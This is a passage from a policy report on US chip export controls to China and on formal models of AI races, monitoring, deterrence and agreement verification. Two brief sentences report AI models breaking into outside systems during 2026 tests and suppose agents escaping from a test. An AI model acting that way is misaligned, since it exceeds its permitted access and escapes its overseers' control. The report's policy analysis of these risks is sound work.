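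In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200, which does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as the H20. The government would take 25 percent of the revenue. Bloomberg reported that White House officials had concluded that Huawei already offered comparable systems and could make a few million of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, at least ten times Kessler's figure for 2025.

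The new figure looks too high. Epoch AI expects about 430,000 chips of that model in 2026. Even three million would equal only about 2.3 million H100s, a tenth of Nvidia's expected output. The officials may have had secret evidence of larger memory supplies, but they published none.

A January 2026 BIS rule limits shipments of a chip to China to half the quantity sold for use in the United States, and requires buyers to screen their own customers to keep out banned users (Federal Register, 2026). Licences reportedly allow each customer to buy up to 75,000 H200s (King). Ten customers buying that many would gain the equivalent of 750,000 H100s, nearly as much computing power as Huawei's whole output for 2026.

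China has been less eager to buy American chips than the US government expected. It restricted imports of the H20 after the United States had lifted its own limits, and Sacks said in December 2025 that China was turning down the H200 because it wanted independence in chips. In spring 2026 ChinaTalk still could not confirm the H200 orders. The argument that sales would keep China dependent on American chips holds only if the Chinese government lets its companies rely on them.

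### The November 2026 rule

*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August 2026 BIS was mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad, after the release of Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. The public announcement of the rule that followed in November includes no findings from that review. BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual way for an agency to introduce its own regulation.

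The rule took effect on 19 November. It controls the chips going into data centres, which avoids the old question of whether using a computer over the internet is an export. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

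Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million on BIS's measure of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At 1.8 kilowatts each, they would use 1.4 megawatts. Satellites could not reliably find a site that small, so BIS will have to rely on customer records. Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among several linked data centres, because the rule counts them together. The rule also covers chips that change use after delivery. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

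A separate part requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the shipment. An American cloud company could therefore equip a Malaysian data centre for American customers without a licence, but would still need one to rent 1,000 H100s there to ByteDance.

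The rule has some loopholes. A Chinese buyer could buy through a company that appears to belong to someone else. The rule also doesn't seem to cover chips that stay in the United States, where Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may legally build data centres and use them from abroad. Even so, companies reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks suspended loans for data centres there.

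### Three bills and a chip that reports its location

*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* reported that by 24 November three export-control bills were on course to be added to the year-end defence bill, with support from both parties and from OpenAI. In early December, Nanos and colleagues still described the legislation as forthcoming.

The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. A president could then no longer act alone to approve a chip like the H200. The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips, including ASML's.

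The Chip Security Act would do the most for monitoring. As introduced, the bill would require advanced chips to be able to confirm their location, and exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. One way to confirm location is for a server in, say, Singapore to send the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and to time the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 4 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds, and a smuggler couldn't shorten that time.

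Such location checks could run every day, and BIS could then send its few export control officers to buyers whose chips had stopped responding. But a chip may stop responding because its owner disconnected it for ordinary security reasons, and a Chinese customer may still be using a chip that responds correctly from Malaysia. A thief who extracted a chip's secret key could also use another machine near the server to respond in the chip's place.

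The requirement might also deter lawful Chinese buyers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing calls in Congress for tracking features. If Chinese companies switch to Huawei to avoid being tracked, the United States will learn less about where their chips are.

### How much difference would strict controls make?

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, compares two paths for American policy. Rhodium measures the compute installed in the United States against all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

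On the transactional path, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American compute, but only through the big American cloud companies. On the strict path, the government restricts rentals, stops much more smuggling and withdraws licences for the H200. Rhodium considers both slow and fast growth in Chinese chip production on each path. The figures show how many times larger the American stock would be.

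| Path | 2027 | 2030, slow Chinese production | 2030, fast Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Assuming the American stock of compute is the same whether or not controls are strict, strict controls would leave China in 2030 with about 30 percent of the compute it would otherwise have if its own production grew slowly, and 60 percent if it grew quickly. Strict controls therefore cut China's compute by a larger share when Huawei produces less, which is why the estimate of Huawei's output matters so much.

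In two of the 2030 results, the United States has five times as much compute as China. In one, it sells access and Chinese production grows slowly; in the other, it enforces strict controls and Chinese production grows fast. Opponents of strict controls think these two outcomes are the most likely, because shortages would push China to build its own industry. If they are right, strict controls would lose the United States years of revenue without increasing its lead in 2030. If Chinese production would grow at the same rate either way, strict controls would clearly leave the United States further ahead.

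The United States would still have a larger lead in 2027 under strict controls. How much that lead matters depends on whether AI systems soon start building their own successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. Rhodium notes that Anthropic and others expect this soon and want the largest possible lead when it happens. Huang's side expects gradual progress, in which case the position in 2030 would matter more than a temporary advantage. Rhodium thinks the most likely result is an inconsistent mix of the two paths, because Trump fears Chinese retaliation and his advisers keep gaining and losing influence.

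### Do controls slow China or speed up its self-reliance?

There is good evidence that the controls are hurting Chinese AI companies now. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* concluded after visits to several leading companies that shortages of compute were holding them back. It cited an estimate that OpenAI alone had about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and returned to Nvidia chips.

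There is also evidence that the controls speed up China's self-reliance, though it is less direct. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that his worries about making advanced chips at home had eased, according to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that the rollout of Chinese chips "seemingly accelerated" as American controls tightened. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) notes that DeepSeek reportedly trained its V4 model on Huawei's chips, which suggests that Huawei has fixed some of the problems that stopped R2. Epoch AI says this could continue as developers who can't get Nvidia chips find faults in Huawei's software and help fix them.

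But extra demand can't produce many more chips while high-bandwidth memory is scarce. Chinese chip designers already want more of it than Chinese factories can make, so refusing to sell Nvidia chips to China is unlikely to raise Huawei's output much in 2026 or 2027. It could raise output later, because customers who expect to depend on Huawei will finance more factories. Even then, controls on chipmaking machines would limit the chips' quality. On very optimistic assumptions about memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

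Selling chips might not have slowed China's efforts to make its own chips either. Beijing was promoting domestic chips long before 2022 and turned away H20s when it could have had them. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) takes the middle position that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead without investment at home, which fits this evidence well.

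The gap between Chinese and American models is a poor test of the controls, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited chips or without distillation. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) said in July 2026 that the American lead had seemingly shrunk to weeks, although government tests of the leading Chinese models have usually found a gap of several months. Tarun Chhabra, head of national security policy at Anthropic, which wants stricter controls, said that the gap was six to nine months and could have been 12 to 18 without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

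### What strict controls would hide

When Nvidia sells chips to China under licence, American officials know the buyer and the quantity. Under a ban, they can lose this information even though some chips still reach China. During the three months in 2025 when H20 sales were blocked, smugglers brought in at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips, according to the Financial Times, and most such sales leave a record only if somebody gets caught.

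Rented chips could be the best source of information. The cloud company knows who is paying and how many chips they use, can often tell training from inference, and can cut off access. So far, most of this information has stayed with the companies. ChinaTalk calls for a rule requiring them to identify their customers to the government, as the Biden administration proposed in January 2024. The government will get some of the same information from licence applications under the November 2026 rule, but only from companies that apply.

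ChinaTalk's range of estimates for Chinese-made chips is much narrower than its ranges for smuggled and rented chips, because analysts can estimate production from memory supplies, take chips apart and read the accounts of Chinese companies that want to sell shares. It is much harder to learn who uses each chip and for what, because Huawei doesn't report its customers to BIS and American officers can't inspect a Huawei chip that contains nothing the US controls.

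If strict controls work, analysts may know China's total compute more accurately, because the two most uncertain parts of the total will shrink, though they will probably know less about what Chinese developers are doing with it. The transactional path would give China more compute, but much of it would sit in data centres run by American companies, whose records Washington could demand.

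## Does knowing more about a rival's AI make a race safer?

Knowing more about a rival's AI can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what a government learns. A government that learns it is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead, but one that finds its rival close behind may take less care over safety to stay in front. Good monitoring is more clearly useful for deterring a rival or checking that it is keeping an agreement.

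### A race in which the winner sets the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and decides how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow the team down, and only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ |
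| s | Its level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| c − s | Its score; the team with the highest score wins |
| 1 − s | The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster |
| e | Enmity, from 0 (teams don't mind who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |
| µ | The importance of capability; when it is high, skimping on safety gains a team relatively little |

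Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. It picks the level of safety that suits it best, given what it expects the others to do.

In one example, two bitter rivals have e = 1 and µ = 2. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and Team B has 1.2. Team A wins in every case, but its precautions depend on what the teams know.

| What the teams know | Team A's safety | Chance of disaster |
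|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | µ ÷ 2e = 1 | 0% |
| Only their own | 1.5 ÷ (1 + e) = 0.75 | 25% |
| Both | (1.5 − 1.2) ÷ e = 0.3 | 70% |

When both capabilities are known, Team A has to plan for the most reckless thing Team B could do, which is to drop all its precautions and score 1.2. Team B has nothing to lose by doing this because it considers Team A's success as bad as a disaster. To stay in front, Team A can have a safety level of at most 0.3.

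If Team B's capability were 0.2, the same knowledge would help. Team A would know it led by 1.3 and take every precaution, so the risk would fall to zero. If it knew only its own capability, it would still choose a safety level of 0.75 and run an unnecessary 25 percent risk.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived also give the average risk over all the capabilities that teams might have.

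| Setting | No capabilities known | Only their own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The differences between these percentages are useful, though the percentages themselves are not forecasts. When capability matters a lot (µ = 4), a team that knows only its own strength takes risks only if it is weak, so the winner takes risks only if both teams are weak. When everyone's capability is known, two strong teams will also take risks if their capabilities are close. With less enmity, sharing information can reduce the risk, as in the third row. With five teams, learning about the others makes almost no difference, because the race is already so dangerous.

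### What if the better team can lose?

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If A and B are the two teams' scores, the chance that Team A wins is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × (A − B)))

The number m measures how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small lead brings victory. With a lead of 0.3, Team A wins 65 percent of the time if m is 2 and 95 percent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of the 2013 model.

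Luck can reverse the effect of information. In one set of simulations, with high enmity (0.9) and µ at 1.44, knowing both capabilities was more dangerous than knowing only one's own when m was above about 6, and safer below that. If a small lead doesn't guarantee victory, a team gains less by cutting corners, and two close rivals who know each other's capabilities both become much more careful. Teams without that knowledge respond more slowly, because a weak team still fears that it is behind.

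Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser can cause a disaster too, for instance by running dangerous tests. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each benefits less from its own care. This version seems closer to AI, since a company doesn't have to win a race for its models to cause harm. In 2026, several American companies' models broke into outside systems during tests.

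Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical cases are less convincing than their mathematics. They argue that the United States rushed to build missiles in the late 1950s because it wrongly believed in a missile gap, and that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this. But by their own figures, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles in 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had only four, and more than 1,000 by 1965. Most of the build-up therefore came after the Americans knew the truth. They also acknowledge that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was apparent that Germany would lose the war, so a programme started out of fear of a rival can continue after that fear has gone.

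### Where does the AI race fall?

The rivalry between the United States and China has several features that make information dangerous in these formal models. Tests usually put the leading Chinese AI models some months behind American ones, the two governments distrust each other, and many people in both countries think the winner will gain a great deal. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another formal study, found that a very hostile rival close behind the leader may use a risky technology before it is safe.

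Decisiveness is harder to judge. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early on, when nobody knows which methods will work, and to rise as researchers become more confident about which ones will. They warned in 2023 that unfounded hype about AI could lead governments to take needless risks. Claims of rapid progress are much better founded now, which suggests that decisiveness has risen. But AI developers release new models every few months, and there may be no single point after which the loser can't recover.

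*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little evidence on how people behave in such races. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This supports the idea that telling a country it is losing may make it less careful, though a laboratory game can't show what a government would do.

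### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that relies heavily on monitoring. They argued that no great power would let a rival gain overwhelming superiority through AI. If one country tried, others could sabotage the project covertly, attack its computers or power supply over the internet, or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Each country would hold back because it expected such a response. They called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

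Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state can respond to a rival's bid for dominance only if it notices the bid in time. Counts of chips and data centres may miss a better training method, and a breakthrough could come faster than rivals can respond. A country could also mistake a harmless project for a threat and attack it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that countries would have to set limits on earlier activities that they can monitor, so that they have time to act.

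The proposal's main trigger is recursive self-improvement, which Rhodium Group describes as a spectrum with no single threshold. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry. No country is known to have sabotaged a data centre in response, so either developers haven't crossed the threshold that would prompt sabotage or there is no agreed threshold.

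Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that deterrence doesn't require perfect surveillance. A government might not start a project if it thought a rival had even a one in three chance of discovering and wrecking it. But this argument only covers the decision to start. The rival would still have to be confident enough to risk a war before it sabotaged the project.

Because the United States leads in AI, it is the more likely target. This kind of deterrence works only if China can see American projects clearly enough to tell ordinary research from a bid for dominance. American efforts to keep Chinese spies out of AI companies, however sensible, would make that harder.

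### Checking an agreement

If the two countries agreed to limit AI, each would want to know that the other was complying. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into checking what a country says it is doing with its chips and making sure it has no other large stocks in use. They describe six ways of doing this:

- security features built into AI chips
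- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each method could in principle verify an agreement alone, and using several would make cheating harder. An advantage of intelligence is that a country may be able to start gathering it without its rival's permission. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective intelligence would be, and note that other countries would struggle to confirm its findings. They treat satellite images only as a supplement.

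Intelligence would be most useful for finding undeclared sites, or an engineer willing to reveal one. It is a poor way to confirm that a declared model is the one a company trained, or that it passed a safety test. Inspectors need access to the computers to check those things, and the technical tools are not ready. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that most of the methods they studied needed years of research, although one device for monitoring chips could probably be designed and tested in under two years. Physical inspections could begin sooner if governments allowed them.

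Inspectors could steal a model or expose trade secrets. But inspections might still let Washington replace some bans on chip sales with rules on how buyers use the chips, as Baker and colleagues suggest.

In the race models, an unrestrained race is more dangerous when two rivals know they are close, but the same knowledge could help them settle on fair limits if they seek an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues note that teams able to coordinate can move away from the reckless choices they would make alone.

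China still needs a reason to sign a deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that it won't accept one that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten trade restrictions to secure a mutual deal. *The IAEA Solution* describes a more generous bargain, in which the laggard gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the prize for winning is large, this bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large, so both sides would need a decent estimate of the gap before negotiating.

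### Slowing the frontier without losing the lead

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work can keep up. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating among democracies, and finally with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

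*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that Amodei's plan also asks Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he again combined AI safety talks with China and firm export controls. The controls matter because a slowdown uses up the American lead if China doesn't slow down too.

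Suppose American developers reach a dangerous capability a year later than they otherwise would, while Chinese developers continue at their present speed. CAISI estimated in July 2026 that the United States led by about six months, so China would reach the capability about six months before the United States. If the lead were actually nine months, China would still be three months earlier. This calculation is a little pessimistic, because Chinese developers would have less to copy if American models improved more slowly. Export controls might also lengthen the lead. Anthropic has argued for securing a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be enough for a one-year delay but might not be enough for a two-year delay.

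In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If that failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long safety research will take, which spying on China cannot settle. But his approach and Amodei's both depend on a good estimate of the American lead, because a government that overestimated it could slow down for too long.

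Chinese officials object to being asked to cooperate and accept restrictions at the same time. According to Stan, China's commerce ministry called Amodei's first essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei wants China's help with pacing while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Although controls may encourage Beijing to bargain, they also give it a reason to hide its progress.

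### When the estimate is wrong

The race models assume that a team's information about its rival is accurate. Suppose that Team A again has a capability of 1.5, but Team B's is only 0.2. If Team A's analysts mistakenly report 1.2, the team will cut its safety level from 1 to 0.3. It would have won with every precaution in place, but it now runs a 70 percent risk of disaster.

Companies and officials can also exaggerate a threat even when their measurements are correct. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination. An intelligence agency could usefully answer those questions. An estimate of the gap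 in months isn't enough to answer them, because factories, energy supplies and alliances also affect what a country can do with a model.

Political pressure is another source of error, though it is hard to prove. Most of the main judgements in the American agencies' 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons were wrong or overstated. In 2005 a presidential commission found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their conclusions, but said that the analysts had worked in an atmosphere that did not encourage doubt. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council after the council had contradicted a White House claim about Venezuela's links to a criminal gang. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. Whatever her reasons, the dismissals may make analysts less willing to challenge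 official claims about Chinese AI.

Pressure could push AI estimates up or down. Supporters of chip sales have already cited high estimates of Huawei's output, while an official who wants a slowdown at home may prefer to hear that China is far behind. Publishing an estimate's method and range, as CAISI does with its tests, makes the estimate harder to distort.

Rivals can also respond to monitoring by hiding more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. If Chinese companies stop publishing their models, worst-case assumptions about them will be harder to disprove.

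Spying can also help a country catch up with its rival. Soviet spies learned how the American bomb worked as well as how far the project had got, and Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that this saved the Soviet programme a year or two. A Chinese agent inside an American AI company might likewise steal a training method as well as report on the company's progress. In the models, that would make the race more dangerous in two ways, because the rivals would be closer together and would know that they were.

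Governments can share some information without revealing who is ahead. Amodei welcomed White House steps in September 2026 towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If one government reported that a company's AI agents had escaped from a test, the other would learn little about the gap between them, but both would have a reason to check their own systems.
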